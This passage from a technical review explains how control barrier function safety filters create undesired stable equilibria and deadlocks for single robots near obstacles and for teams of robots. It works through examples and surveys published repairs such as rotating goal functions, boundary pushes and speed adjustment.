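The decay rate cannot remove a stopping point, but it can change which paths end there. In one example, w = 6 and the point starts at (4, 4), well to the right of the disc. With a = 50, the filter does nothing until the point is very close to the disc. The unfiltered path reaches the right-hand side of the disc below the saddle at (1.37, 3.6), and the point slides down round the disc to the goal.

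With a = 1 the filter acts from the start. It slows the approach to the disc but does not change the motion around it. At that distance the proposal moves the point upwards around the centre. The point is above the saddle by the time it nears the edge, and it ends up at the top. So a more cautious filter, with the same controller, obstacle and start, turns a success into a deadlock.

### Dents and corners

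The tilt argument also applies to obstacles that are not round. When the point moves to one side on a convex obstacle, the correction tilts outwards, which helps the point escape. In a dent, the correction tilts inwards and adds to the inward pull of the proposal. Mestres and colleagues analyse a peanut-shaped obstacle with its dent facing away from the goal. Even the controller that weights both directions equally, which gets round every disc, has a stable undesired equilibrium in that dent.

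Where the boundaries of two obstacles cross, the filter has two rules to satisfy, and the condition on the unfiltered motion becomes looser:

F = −g·gᵀ(c₁∇h₁ + c₂∇h₂), with c₁ and c₂ zero or positive.

Where two obstacles overlap, a whole range of proposed directions can stop the system, instead of just one. If two discs of radius 1.5, centred at (−1, 3) and (1, 3), replace the single disc, their edges cross in a notch at (0, 4.12). A point in the notch stops if the proposal is within about 42 degrees of straight down. With p = −x the notch is stable, and everything that reaches the far side of the pair within about 1.47 metres to the left or right of the notch ends up there. Much of the theory assumes that boundaries do not touch. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025) extend it to crossings, for both the plain safety filter and the older kind of program in which researchers first noticed the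 problem.

### How researchers found the problem

That older program is the one in which Ames and colleagues made reaching the goal a soft requirement. It has no proposed action. The designer instead supplies a function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, such as a squared distance, and requires V to fall at a certain rate. The program may miss the target rate by an amount δ, at a cost. In full, it minimises ‖u‖² + k·δ² subject to

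dV/dt ≤ −γ(V) + δ and dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where k sets the price of missing the target and γ is an increasing function. By 2020 engineers had applied programs of this type to walking robots, teams of robots and cruise control.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that such a program can stop the system permanently at the edge of an obstacle, even with simple dynamics and one convex obstacle. Their example is the disc model with V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂². The downhill direction of V is −(6x₁, x₂), the proposal with w = 6. In simulation, paths that started near the top of the disc ended there, as did one from (4, 4). Paths also got stuck at the disc in two further simulations where a drift acted on the point.

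A point held against the disc slides along the edge in whichever direction lowers V. V is 10.1 at the top, rises to 12.15 at the two saddles, and falls to 1.1 at the bottom. The top is therefore a local minimum of V along the edge, so the system settles there even though V is far lower at the goal. If V weighted the horizontal and vertical directions equally, the top would be the point on the edge where V is highest.

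On the boundary, the stopping points of this program are where ∇V = c·∇h with c > 0. A plain filter given the proposal −∇V has the same stopping points, and for a point that sets its own velocity they are stable in the same cases. The soft requirement multiplies the speed along the edge by a positive number, k·γ(V), so the point still returns to the top, though it may do so faster or slower.

The 2020 paper's general test for stability needs some care, because the paper's own example does not meet it. Under Theorem 2 in the preprint, the equilibrium is stable if the matrix H_V − c·H_h is positive definite, meaning that it has a positive value in every direction. H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h. For the disc and these weights, H_V is 6 sideways and 1 vertically, and c·H_h is 3 in both directions. The difference is 3 sideways and −2 vertically, so it is not positive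 definite.

The theorem is correct because it gives only a sufficient condition, and the example may be stable without meeting it. But the condition is stronger than necessary. The proof in the paper's appendix uses only directions along the boundary, and the example passes the test for those directions with a value of 3. The vertical direction can be left out because the barrier rule already handles it, at the rate a.

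The full-matrix condition also depends on which function h the designer uses to describe the obstacle. If h is the plain distance to the disc instead of a squared one, c becomes 4.5, the vertical second derivative of h becomes zero, and the difference is 3 sideways and 1 vertically. The condition then holds, even though the disc, V and the equilibrium are the same. The test along the boundary gives 3 with either h.

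In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, Reis and Aguiar (2024) use a Jacobian containing a projection that removes everything except motion along the boundary. They conclude that an equilibrium's stability depends only on the shapes of V and h if the system does not move without an input and its inputs can move the state in every direction. In the plane, the obstacle's edge and the line of constant V touch at the equilibrium, which is stable if the line of constant V bends more sharply. At the top of the disc with w = 6, that line bends like a circle of radius 0.75 metres, more sharply than the disc, whose radius is 1.5 metres. With w = 1, it bends like a circle of radius 4.5 metres.

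The soft-goal program can also stop a system in the interior of the safe set, far from any obstacle, which a plain filter around a working controller cannot do. Consider a point on a line with its goal at 0 and a weak drift that carries it away from the goal at 0.1·x metres per second. Let V = x²/2, γ(V) = V and k = 5. As the point nears the goal, V shrinks and the program gains less from reducing it. At 20 centimetres from the goal, the control effort balances the drift and the point stays there. If it starts closer, it moves out to 20 centimetres. With k = 500, the distance is 2 centimetres.

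Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, located all the equilibria of this program, in the interior and on the boundary, and showed how to choose its parameter so that unwanted ones disappear or stay close to the goal. The example shows why it matters where a system has stopped. If it stopped in the interior, the safety rule was not holding it back, so removing the obstacle would change nothing.

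### What noise does to a stopped system

Engineers can reasonably hope that small disturbances will free a robot stuck at a saddle. With w = 1, the only paths that end at the top of the disc start exactly on the vertical axis above it. Mestres and colleagues give the general argument for saddles in the plane. The paths that lead into a saddle form a curve, which has no area, so a random starting point has probability zero of lying on it.

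Any displacement along the edge then grows by a factor of e² every second. A point that reaches the edge 1 millimetre to one side of the top clears the disc after 4.3 seconds, and one a thousandth of a millimetre to the side takes 7.7 seconds. A steady sideways push of 1 centimetre per second frees a point exactly on the saddle in about 3.5 seconds.

Friction can hold a robot near a saddle even when it should escape according to the equations. The applied action is nearly zero close to the saddle, so a drive that ignored commands below 1 centimetre per second would leave a robot standing if it stopped within 5 millimetres of the top.

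With w = 6, the same push of 1 centimetre per second moves the point only 3.3 millimetres from the top, where the return speed of 3s matches the push. When the push ends, the point returns to the top. A steady push along the edge would have to exceed 1.8 metres per second to carry the point over the saddle.

Han, Wang and Wang (2026) conclude in *Eliminating Persistent Boundary Residence via Matrosov-Type Auxiliary Functions* that small perturbations or implementation noise cannot, in general, remove a deadlock at an asymptotically stable equilibrium. They draw on Malkin's total stability, a classical result that a system near such an equilibrium stays near it under any sufficiently small disturbance, even one that never stops.

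Random noise, however, could eventually carry the point over the saddle through a long enough run of pushes in the same direction. The average wait depends very steeply on the strength of the noise. Suppose the noise acts along the edge and would on its own spread the point by about 10 centimetres in a second. The standard formula for escape from a valley then gives an average wait of around e⁴⁰⁵ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Noise ten times as strong would reduce the wait to roughly a minute, but few people would accept that much noise in a robot running beside an obstacle.

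## How many such stopping points exist and how to remove them

In the disc model, the filtered system has one undesired equilibrium when w = 1 and three when w = 6. Mestres and colleagues prove that a single bounded obstacle in the plane always produces an odd number of them, so there is always at least one. With a smooth filter, the best possible result is a single saddle, which almost every path avoids.

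### The counts in the plane

When the unsafe set is one bounded obstacle, there are 2l − 1 undesired equilibria for some whole number l, of which l are saddles and l − 1 are stable. The disc model fits this rule, with l = 1 when w = 1 and l = 2 when w = 6.

When the safe set is bounded, like the inside of a room, the number is even and half of the points are saddles. The number can be zero. In a circular room centred on the goal, the controller p = −x always points away from the wall, so the filter never has to act. A less direct controller can get stuck even in an empty circular room. In one of the paper's examples, the room has a radius of 3.16 metres, its centre is 2 metres above the goal, and the controller is

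p = −(5x₁ − 8x₂, 2x₁ − 3x₂).

Without the filter, this controller reaches the goal from everywhere, but by a wide detour. From (3, 3) it first moves away from the goal, at 9 metres per second to the right and 3 upwards. With the filter, the wall blocks this motion, so (3, 3) is a stable stopping point. The matching saddle is nearby at (3.16, 2.12).

The proof uses the paths that lead into the saddles, which divide the plane into regions because paths cannot cross. With w = 6, the two paths that end at the saddles divide the plane around the disc into two regions. Paths that start in one region end at the goal, and paths that start in the other end at the top of the disc. In general, l saddles around an obstacle make l regions, each with exactly one stable end point. One of these is the goal, so there are l − 1 other stable stopping points. In a bounded safe set, l saddles make l + 1 regions,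 so there are l stable stopping points besides the goal.

The rule for bounded safe sets needs an unstated condition, that the set has no holes. In a large circular room centred on the goal, with the disc as a pillar inside it and p = −x, the only undesired equilibrium is the saddle on the far side of the pillar, but the rule predicts an even number. The proof fails here because a single cut from the pillar to the wall doesn't divide the room in two.

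The Poincaré–Hopf theorem relates the equilibria of a flow to the holes in its region. In both cases, it implies that the saddles outnumber the stable undesired equilibria by the number of separate obstacles, so a room with ten pillars has at least ten saddles.

All these counts assume that some action always satisfies the barrier rule with room to spare, and that every undesired equilibrium is either stable or a saddle. The second assumption can fail in borderline cases. Suppose the controller closes the vertical distance at a rate of 1 per second, and the distance along a line tilted 30 degrees from vertical at 2 per second:

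p = −(2x₁, x₂ + 1.73x₁).

The disc now has two stopping points. One is a saddle at the top. The other is 60 degrees to the left, and it attracts points above it and repels points below it. If the tilt is less than 30 degrees, this second point splits into a stable point and a saddle, for a total of three stopping points, and if the tilt is more than 30 degrees, it vanishes. So the threshold of w = 3 from the earlier calculation applies only when the controller's two axes are at right angles. With tilted axes, a ratio of 2 can be enough to trap the point.

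### Why one saddle always remains

Mestres and colleagues use a 1987 theorem by Koditschek to show that at least one stopping point exists. The theorem implies that no continuous controller can both avoid a bounded obstacle and reach the goal from every safe starting point.

Suppose a ring of starting points surrounds both the disc and the goal, and all the points move at once. Under a continuous rule, points that start close together stay close together for any finite time, so the ring stays in one piece. If every point reached the goal, the ring would shrink to a small loop beside the disc. It would have to pass through the disc to get there, so at least one starting point must fail to reach the goal.

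A discontinuous rule can avoid this. For example, a robot could pass the obstacle on the left if it starts on or left of the vertical axis, and on the right otherwise. This splits the ring at the axis. The robot then has to remember its decision, because a small sensing error near the axis could reverse it.

### Which settings of the filter matter

Changing the barrier function or the decay rate does not remove a stopping point, as the equilibrium condition showed, and it does not change the point's stability either. On the boundary h is zero, so the barrier rule reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0 and the decay rate drops out. The filter cancels motion out of the safe set, and only the direction of ∇h affects how it does so. Two barrier functions with the same boundary therefore produce the same motion along it.

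Chen and colleagues show the same thing with eigenvalues. Under mild conditions, changing the decay rate changes only the eigenvalue −a. The other eigenvalues, which determine whether the point is stable or a saddle, don't change.

One setting does matter. Both papers allow the filter to put a different price on corrections in different directions, so that it minimises vᵀGv instead of ‖v‖², where v is the correction and G is a matrix of prices. The equilibrium condition then becomes

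F = −c·g·G⁻¹·gᵀ∇h for some c > 0,

and G stays in it. In the disc model, let sideways corrections cost q times as much as vertical ones. When the filter cancels the downward push at the top of the disc, a point displaced sideways by s now receives a sideways correction of 3s/q instead of 3s, so

ds/dt = (3/q − w)·s.

With w = 6, the top is a saddle if q is below 0.5. On the rest of the edge, the old result also holds with w replaced by w·q, so the two other equilibria disappear at the same threshold.

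A natural choice is q = 1/6, which penalizes corrections less in the direction where the controller is fast. With this choice, the point never gets farther from the goal while it slides along a boundary. On a disc, it can stop only at the place farthest from the goal, which is a saddle wherever the disc is.

This works because the point can move in any direction. With a single input, G is a number and has no effect. The filter also no longer picks the action closest to the proposal in the ordinary sense, and may make larger sideways corrections than a designer would like. If the obstacle has a dent, the distance from the goal can have a local minimum along the boundary, and the point can still stop there.

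### When the controller cannot help

With two state variables and one input, a linear controller does not affect motion along the boundary. Staying on the boundary requires dh/dt = 0, and this condition determines the input. The location and stability of each stopping point therefore depend on the system and the shape of the safe set.

Chen and colleagues prove that a linear system of this kind has exactly one undesired equilibrium at a disc-shaped obstacle, and that it is a saddle. Mestres and colleagues prove that a bounded safe set contains no undesired equilibria if the straight line from the goal to every point on the set's edge stays inside the set.

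Other obstacle shapes can trap the agent. In one example from Mestres and colleagues, the obstacle is a cup that opens away from the goal. For every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter, the filtered system has a stable equilibrium on the inside wall of the cup, at (3.16, 7.62). From their numbers, a point displaced along the wall returns at a rate of about 1.45 per second, whatever the controller's gains. They note that a nonlinear controller might avoid the problem. It could, for instance, steer out of the cup before reaching the wall.

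In another example, a whole stretch of the boundary consists of stopping points. The system is

dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,

and the safe set requires x₂ ≥ 0 wherever x₁ is between −2 and −1. The goal is at the origin, to the right. Every point of that stretch with x₂ = 0 is an undesired equilibrium, again for every linear controller that works without the filter. In fact no safe controller of any kind can cross the stretch, because x₁ increases only when x₂ is negative. Only a different safe set would help.

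### Paths that never stop

A filtered system can also fail without coming to rest. Suppose dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ and the input u sets dx₂/dt. The controller u = −4x₁ − 3x₂ brings both variables to zero from any starting point. To bring x₁ down from a large positive value, it must first push x₂ below −x₁.

With the added safety requirement x₂ ≥ −1, no permitted value of x₂ can stop x₁ from growing once it exceeds 1, because its growth rate is at least x₁ − 1. If x₁ starts at 2, it is at least 149 after five seconds. The barrier rule holds throughout, because h = x₂ + 1 never becomes negative. Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has a safe set with a straight edge that allows this kind of escape.

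If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, as it is around an obstacle, a large enough decay rate prevents such runaways for all starting points in any given bounded region. The filter then leaves the original controller unchanged far from the obstacle, and that controller pulls the system back.

In the plane, a large enough decay rate also rules out limit cycles, closed loops that a system can follow forever. Every bounded path then ends at the goal or at an undesired equilibrium. This is no longer true in three dimensions. The paper's counterexample has a sphere of radius 1 whose centre is 2 metres from the goal, and the system's own motion closes the sideways distance six times as fast as the distance along the axis through the sphere. Rotating the disc model with w = 6 about its vertical axis gives this system and turns the two saddles at 66 degrees into a ring around the sphere.

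The system also turns about the axis at 1 radian per second, so a point on the ring circles it every 6.3 seconds and never leaves. Because the ring is on the boundary, it exists for every barrier function and every decay rate. The disc calculation shows that the ring repels points on either side of it along the sphere, as the saddles do, so a path has to start in exactly the right place to end there. Many other paths still end at the stable point on the far side of the sphere.

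### Stopping far from any obstacle

The soft-goal program can also stop a system inside the safe set, as it did with the drifting point on a line. A pole balanced upright shows this more clearly. Let x₁ be its lean and x₂ the rate at which the lean changes, with

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ + u.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* analyses this system with a goal function V and a safe set that extends to x₁ = ±7 when the pole is still. (The paper's first equation has an extra minus sign, which its own calculations drop.) The pole can come to rest at a constant lean of

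x₁ = ±√(112/(15k)),

where k is the price of missing the target rate for V. With k = 10, the pole stops at a lean of 0.86, and with k = 1 at 2.7. The program finds it cheaper to hold the pole there with a steady push than to straighten it. With k = 0.1, the formula gives 8.6, which is outside the safe set, and in the simulations the system came to rest on the boundary instead. An engineer who saw only that run might blame the barrier, although raising k above about 0.15 is what lets the pole stop inside.

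These interior points can also form a continuum. Suppose a point in the plane drifts away from the goal at a speed equal to its distance from it, V is half the squared distance, and the target rate equals V. Then every point on the circle of radius √(2/k) around the goal is an equilibrium. With k = 50, the radius is 20 centimetres.

But raising k doesn't remove the stopping points caused by an obstacle. In the paper's example, the obstacle is a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), and the system drifts towards the goal by itself. The point (0, 6) behind the disc remains an equilibrium for every positive k.

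### Repairing the soft-goal program

To remove interior stopping points, the paper starts with a nominal controller that already makes V fall at the target rate. The program then minimises the size of the departure from this controller, rather than the size of the whole action, under the same two constraints. Away from the boundary, the nominal controller meets both constraints by itself, so the system follows it and doesn't stop short of the goal.

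For the point on a line with a drift of 0.1·x, the nominal controller could be −1.1x. The old program with k = 5 leaves the point 20 centimetres from the goal, and the new one brings it to the goal.

This needs no assumptions beyond those of the original program, because a suitable V already guarantees that some action makes V fall fast enough. It removes all undesired equilibria inside the safe set, and those on the boundary where the input cannot change h. It does not remove boundary equilibria where the input can change h, which are the kind that traps the point in the disc model.

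### Rotating the goal function

Reis and colleagues go after the boundary equilibria directly. For a point that sets its own velocity, these occur where the gradients of V and h are parallel, so the controller turns V about the goal to keep them from lining up. It does this in four steps:

1. It stores an extra variable, the angle by which V has turned. The angle starts at zero, and a second, virtual input controls how fast it changes.
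2. It computes a number D that is zero when the two gradients are parallel and positive otherwise.
3. It adds a third constraint to the program, a barrier rule of its own, which keeps D at or above a small value ε near the obstacle.
4. It solves for the real input and the turning rate together.

A system at rest on the boundary would have D = 0, which the third constraint forbids. In their simulation, with the disc and weights w = 6, ε is 0.1, so the slope of V along the disc's edge must be at least 0.3. At the top, V has to turn by only 0.76 degrees to achieve this. As the point slides round, V must keep turning so that the place on the edge where V is lowest stays ahead of the point. All the simulated paths reached the goal, including the one from (4, 4) that got stuck before. So did the paths in two further simulations with a drift.

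The proof assumes that the obstacle is convex, that there are as many independent inputs as state variables, and that V is not the same in every direction, since rotating a perfectly round V does not change it. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* also points out that Reis and colleagues assume, without proof, that the larger program always has a solution.

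The ring argument still applies, since the stored angle always starts at zero. As long as the program's solution varies continuously, some starting point must fail. In the disc model, a point directly above the disc is one example. The problem there is the same on the left and the right, and the program has a single best solution, so that solution can neither move the agent sideways nor turn V. The agent can satisfy the third constraint only by backing away from the disc, and it never gets past.

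The third constraint would also prevent the system from resting at the goal, because the gradient of V is zero there and so D is zero too. A fading factor weakens the constraint far from the obstacle, but the paper only requires this factor to approach zero as h grows without limit. The factor has to be exactly zero at the goal for the system to settle there.

### Choosing the controller or the obstacle's shape

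A designer who can choose the controller may not need any of this. For one disc, Mestres and colleagues show that a controller always leaves a single saddle if its fast axis points from the goal to the disc's centre and its slow axis is at right angles, as with p = −(x₁, 6x₂). But a second disc along the slow axis may trap the moving point. With this p, for example, a disc of radius 1.5 at (3, 0) has a stable stopping point on its far side. A controller with equal rates in all directions leaves one saddle per disc, as long as the discs are well apart.

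Even equal rates fail in the notch between the two overlapping discs at (−1, 3) and (1, 3). With the 2025 stability analysis by Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, a designer can check whether such a notch is a stable stopping point. The designer can remove the notch by covering both obstacles with one disc of radius 2.5 centred at (0, 3), which leaves only a saddle when p = −x. This disc takes up 19.6 square metres instead of 12.6, and its larger size lowers the threshold for w from 3, the value for the original single disc, to 2.2.

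### Adding motion along the boundary

Another approach is to push the point sideways whenever it is close to an obstacle. A push parallel to the boundary does not change h, so it doesn't affect safety.

In the disc model with w = 6, a clockwise push of 2 metres per second near the edge, fading smoothly farther out, removes the stable point and one of the saddles. It exceeds the 1.8 metres per second needed to overcome the controller's pull towards the top. The other saddle moves to about 82 degrees left of the top, where the controller pulls the agent anticlockwise at the same speed as the push. The number of stopping points drops from three to one, as the rule for a single obstacle requires. On the right-hand side the agent slows to 0.2 metres per second at one place, so a push only slightly above the threshold would cause a long delay there.

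The condition that Han, Wang and Wang use to limit time near the boundary also keeps the point from resting anywhere on the disc's edge. The condition switches on abruptly when the point enters the layer around the disc, so the ring argument does not apply. Two neighbouring points, one that just enters the layer and one that just misses it, can go round opposite sides.

Because the designer fixes the direction in advance, the detour can be long. With w = 6, a point held against the disc leaves it 156 degrees from the top, on either side. Without the added condition, a point that arrives 150 degrees to the left of the top would slide another 6 degrees and leave. If it has to go clockwise, it travels up the left side, over the top and down the right, through 306 degrees, or 8 metres of edge. Choosing the direction on arrival and keeping it until the point leaves would avoid most of that detour,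 but would require remembering one decision per obstacle. Robots that avoid one another can use a similar rule if they all pass on the same side.

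## Deadlock between robots that avoid one another

The obstacles so far have been stationary. When the obstacle is another robot with its own goal and safety filter, the two robots can stop each other from moving. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) describes what this deadlock looks like when every robot runs its own barrier filter. The same three researchers extended the analysis in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022).

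### A balance of forces

Every robot must stay at least D metres from every other. For two robots at positions x_i and x_j, the barrier function is

h = ‖x_i − x_j‖² − D².

The robots share the barrier rule equally. Robot i's filter requires

(x_i − x_j)·u_i ≥ −(a/4)·h,

and robot j's filter requires the same with i and j exchanged. Adding the two halves gives dh/dt ≥ −a·h. At the boundary, where h = 0, neither robot may move towards the other at all, even if the other is backing away.

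Suppose the controller of robot i proposes k_i(y_i − x_i), a velocity towards its goal y_i with gain k_i. The robot then stands still short of its goal exactly when

k_i(y_i − x_i) + Σ c_ij(x_i − x_j) = 0, with every c_ij zero or positive,

where the sum runs over the robots that are exactly D away. Grover and colleagues read this as a balance of forces. The goal pulls the robot, and its neighbours push back like compressed springs of stiffness c_ij. A neighbour farther away than D does not push. Every stuck robot therefore has at least one neighbour at exactly the minimum distance, so the deadlocked states lie on the boundary of the safe set. Grover and colleagues also prove that such states exist for any gain and any D.

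The robots in the 2019 paper control their acceleration, within limits, and the barrier function includes their braking distance. Robots at rest need no braking distance, so they too get stuck exactly D apart.

### Two robots head-on

Two robots on a line must swap places, one moving from −2 to 2 metres and the other from 2 to −2, while staying at least 1 metre apart. With a gain of 1, each controller initially proposes 4 metres per second. If a = 1, the filters initially limit each robot to 0.94 metres per second. After five seconds the gap is 1.05 metres, and it keeps shrinking towards 1 metre. The robots settle at −0.5 and 0.5 metres, where each controller still proposes 2.5 metres per second and each filter cancels all of it.

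Grover and colleagues prove that two robots will deadlock, whatever their gains, if they start on the line through their goals and each has to get past the other. Neither the velocities their controllers propose nor the filters' corrections ever have a sideways component. In the example, tripling one robot's gain doesn't change where the robots stop. The filters are active throughout, and the only difference is that one controller ends up proposing 7.5 metres per second.

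The position of one robot relative to the other shows how fragile this deadlock is. The relative position starts at (−4, 0), its goal is (4, 0), and the forbidden region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. This is the disc model again, and by the earlier stability test for one agent it has a single saddle. If the line between the robots has turned by an angle θ from head-on, then at the minimum distance

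dθ/dt = 4·sin θ.

Robots that are 1 centimetre out of line when they meet turn 104 degrees around each other and can separate after 1.4 seconds. If they are 1 millimetre out of line, they can separate after 2 seconds.

Unequal gains do not change this. Small sideways displacements of the pair grow or decay at two rates, whose product is −k₁·k₂ times the distance between the goals, divided by D. This product is always negative, so one kind of displacement always grows. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) report in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* that Jankovic, Santillo and Wang identified the two-robot deadlock as an unstable saddle in 2024.

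In experiments, Grover and colleagues also found that two wheeled robots got stuck only if they faced each other exactly. Sensor noise made this hard to arrange, so they had to start the robots in a deadlocked position to test their method for resolving deadlock.

They also prove that the set of two-robot deadlocks has measure zero, because in a deadlock the robots' distances from their goals must add up to the distance between the goals plus D (in the example, 2.5 + 2.5 = 4 + 1). However, deadlock is rare here because the equilibrium is a saddle, not because the set has measure zero.

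### Three robots and more

With three robots, the deadlock can be much harder to escape. Suppose they stand at the corners of a triangle with 1-metre sides, each with its goal 2 metres beyond the centre on the opposite side. Each robot's filter forbids any movement towards either neighbour. The neighbours lie 30 degrees to the left and right of the direction to the centre, so the filter cancels the proposed movement entirely whenever it points within 30 degrees of that direction. All three robots stay stuck even if the triangle turns by up to 38 degrees, and a nudge moves them to another resting place nearby.

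The local filters cause this deadlock. Rotating the whole triangle would keep the distances between the robots the same, but each robot would have to move partly towards a neighbour, and its own filter cannot assume that the neighbour will move away. A joint filter, which chooses all three actions in one program, would allow the rotation. Once the triangle had turned by 1 degree, it would keep turning, and the robots could separate after about 1.5 seconds.

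Grover and colleagues prove that three identical robots in a symmetrical arrangement like this one always deadlock. They also observed the deadlock in simulation and with real robots.

The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the size of the team. Grover and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each robot and a line between any two robots at exactly the minimum distance. For two, three and four robots, a computer search found 1, 4 and 18 graphs that a deadlock can produce. Chains and rings alone give

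(N + 1)·(N − 1)!/2

graphs for N robots, or 15 of the 18 when N = 4. For ten robots the formula gives almost two million. This counts labelled patterns, many of which differ only in which robot stands where, and it does not indicate how often robots fall into them. It does rule out a repair that needs a separate analysis of every pattern, and Grover and colleagues restrict the rest of their work to two and three robots.

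### Corridors, crossings and motor limits

The saddle's instability lets two robots get past each other only if they have room to pass. Suppose the pair from the head-on example meets in a corridor where their centres can be at most 60 centimetres apart sideways. Any small offset still grows, but the robots end up against opposite walls, still 80 centimetres apart along the corridor. The force balance holds there with the walls included, and this equilibrium is stable. One robot would have to retreat to end the deadlock, and neither controller proposes that.

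Robots can also deadlock at crossings, for a different reason. Suppose two robots drive on fixed paths that cross at a right angle, each proposing 1 metre per second, with local filters and the same 1-metre rule. At the boundary neither filter permits any advance, so the robots can get stuck indefinitely anywhere on a quarter circle of positions. For example, they can stop with the first robot 10 centimetres from the crossing and the second 99.5 centimetres away. The first could drive straight through if the second backed up by 5 millimetres. A joint filter would send the first robot on at 0.89 metres per second while the second reversed at 9 centimetres per second.

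Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, found the same weakness in randomised simulations, where robots that calculated only their own actions had more trouble reaching their destinations than robots that calculated everyone's. However, one decentralised policy performed as well as the centralised controller without communication. In that policy, each robot estimates all the robots' actions and corrects its estimate by observing what the others do.

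Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, go further and state that deadlocks remain stable under purely local policies. This is too broad for two robots in open space, where the head-on deadlock is a saddle even with local filters, so a nudge can free them. It is a fair description of the triangle and the crossing, where a nudge does not free any of the robots.

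Limits on acceleration can also lead to deadlock. A robot with several neighbours has to obey several rules at once, and sometimes no action within its limits satisfies them all. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) notes that such conflicts persist even when each agent's motion is simple. When the rules conflict, some filters fall back on braking, which may itself produce a deadlock, as Rostomyan and colleagues point out. The limits do not hold a stuck robot in place, since its applied acceleration is zero.

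### Turning the robots around each other

The simplest fix is to detect the deadlock and add a small random push. Grover and colleagues reject this because the filter that caused the deadlock then takes over again, so the deadlock may recur. The push can also break the safety rule.

Their own method has three stages:

1. The robots run their ordinary barrier filters until the applied actions are close to zero while the goals are still some way off.
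2. They turn around each other at exactly the minimum distance, with their common centre fixed, until they have swapped sides.
3. They drive to their goals with their original controllers and no filter.

In the head-on example, each robot travels 1.57 metres around a half circle, from −0.5 to 0.5 or the reverse, and then has a clear path. Grover and colleagues prove for two robots that the distance between them never decreases in the last stage and that both reach their goals. They describe the extension to three robots as trivial. They demonstrated the method in simulation and on small wheeled Khepera robots, in teams of two and three, but did not report a success rate over repeated trials.

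The proof assumes that the robots move exactly as commanded. During the turn, h stays at zero, so any tracking error towards the other robot breaks the rule unless D includes a buffer. The turn also needs open space, which a corridor does not have. Each robot computes its own action but has to know the other's goal, because the final angle depends on where both goals are. With three robots, the method handles the triangle but not the chain, in which one robot stands between two others. Grover and colleagues never saw a chain in their tests, but that is weak evidence that chains won't form in larger or less symmetrical teams.

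### Changing speed before the robots meet

Robots on crossing paths can avoid the standstill if one of them slows down early. For example, if two robots are each 3 metres from a right-angled crossing and travelling at 1 metre per second, slowing one to about 0.6 metres per second keeps them at least 1 metre apart. If it slows down when both are 6 metres away, 0.78 metres per second is enough.

Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, build this into a controller that plans several steps ahead under barrier constraints. They call doorways, hallways and crossings "social mini-games". Each robot uses the geometry of the scene to detect a coming deadlock and changes its speed slightly to prevent it. They tested the method on small racing cars, a wheeled Jackal robot and a four-legged Spot. They report that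 it led to smaller speed changes and detours than the methods they compared it with, and that the robots passed through the gaps at the same rate as people.

This method is not fully decentralised, because a central auction decides which robot goes first if their speeds are identical to within numerical precision. Chandra and colleagues say that this rarely happens in practice. *LiveNet* (2024), which puts a similar rule into a learned controller, has each robot project both paths forward and yield if it would reach the crossing point second. The projection assumes that the other robot will keep its speed and heading, which is wrong if that robot is also adjusting its speed.

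The method of Sinhmar and colleagues instead amplifies small differences between robots. Each robot stays on its path and stores a number that raises its speed when positive and lowers it when negative. Evidence of a conflict increases this number if the robot is due to arrive first and decreases it if the robot is due second. The larger the number's magnitude, the more strongly the robot responds to new evidence. One robot's change of speed also alters the arrival times that the other observes, so a tiny initial difference grows until the order is settled. A perfect tie is still an equilibrium, though unstable.

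Sinhmar and colleagues derive conditions on sensing range, gains, response times and motor limits under which any number of robots settle their order in finite time without communicating, colliding or deadlocking. They tested the method in large simulations and on hardware. It changes only the robots' speeds, so a head-on meeting like the one in the worked example still requires a new path.

### Switching a repair on only when needed

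The turning goal function of Reis and colleagues, described among the single-agent repairs, also works for teams, but the agents start their detours too early. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, add an indicator that activates the function when an agent's position is risky. The risk is averaged over the other agents. It is higher when they are closer and when the agent's last action brought it nearer to violating the barrier constraints. A smooth function maps the risk to a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much the agent follows the turned goal function instead of the original.

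In a simulation, four agents started 10 metres from the centre, one on each of four sides, and had to swap places. With the ordinary soft-goal program they stalled near the centre after about 70 time steps. They reached their goals with either repair, and sooner with the indicator. In symmetrical arrangements of up to 12 agents, with ten trials for each, agents using the indicator were on average closer to their goals after 500 steps than agents using the original repair. This measures speed, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many runs succeeded. Four real robots also swapped places around a fifth that stood still in the middle.

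The indicator's guarantee has two gaps. First, it does not cover an agent that starts with its goal direction lined up exactly with another agent, as happens when four agents each swap places with the one opposite. As a fallback, Zhang and colleagues have the agent stop and turn its goal function at a small constant rate. Second, the indicator multiplies one of the constraints, and multiplying an inequality by a positive number does not change it. That constraint switches off only because the computer treats very small values as zero, which a remark in the paper allows.

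Each agent computes its own action, but it needs the states and velocities of all the others to compute the risk measure. In the experiment, a motion-capture system broadcast the robots' positions. *FORMULA* (2026), a method for robots that travel in formation, also triggers its repair only when an indicator signals a stall. In its test, four robots got through a crossing where they would otherwise have stalled.

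### Deciding in advance who tends to yield

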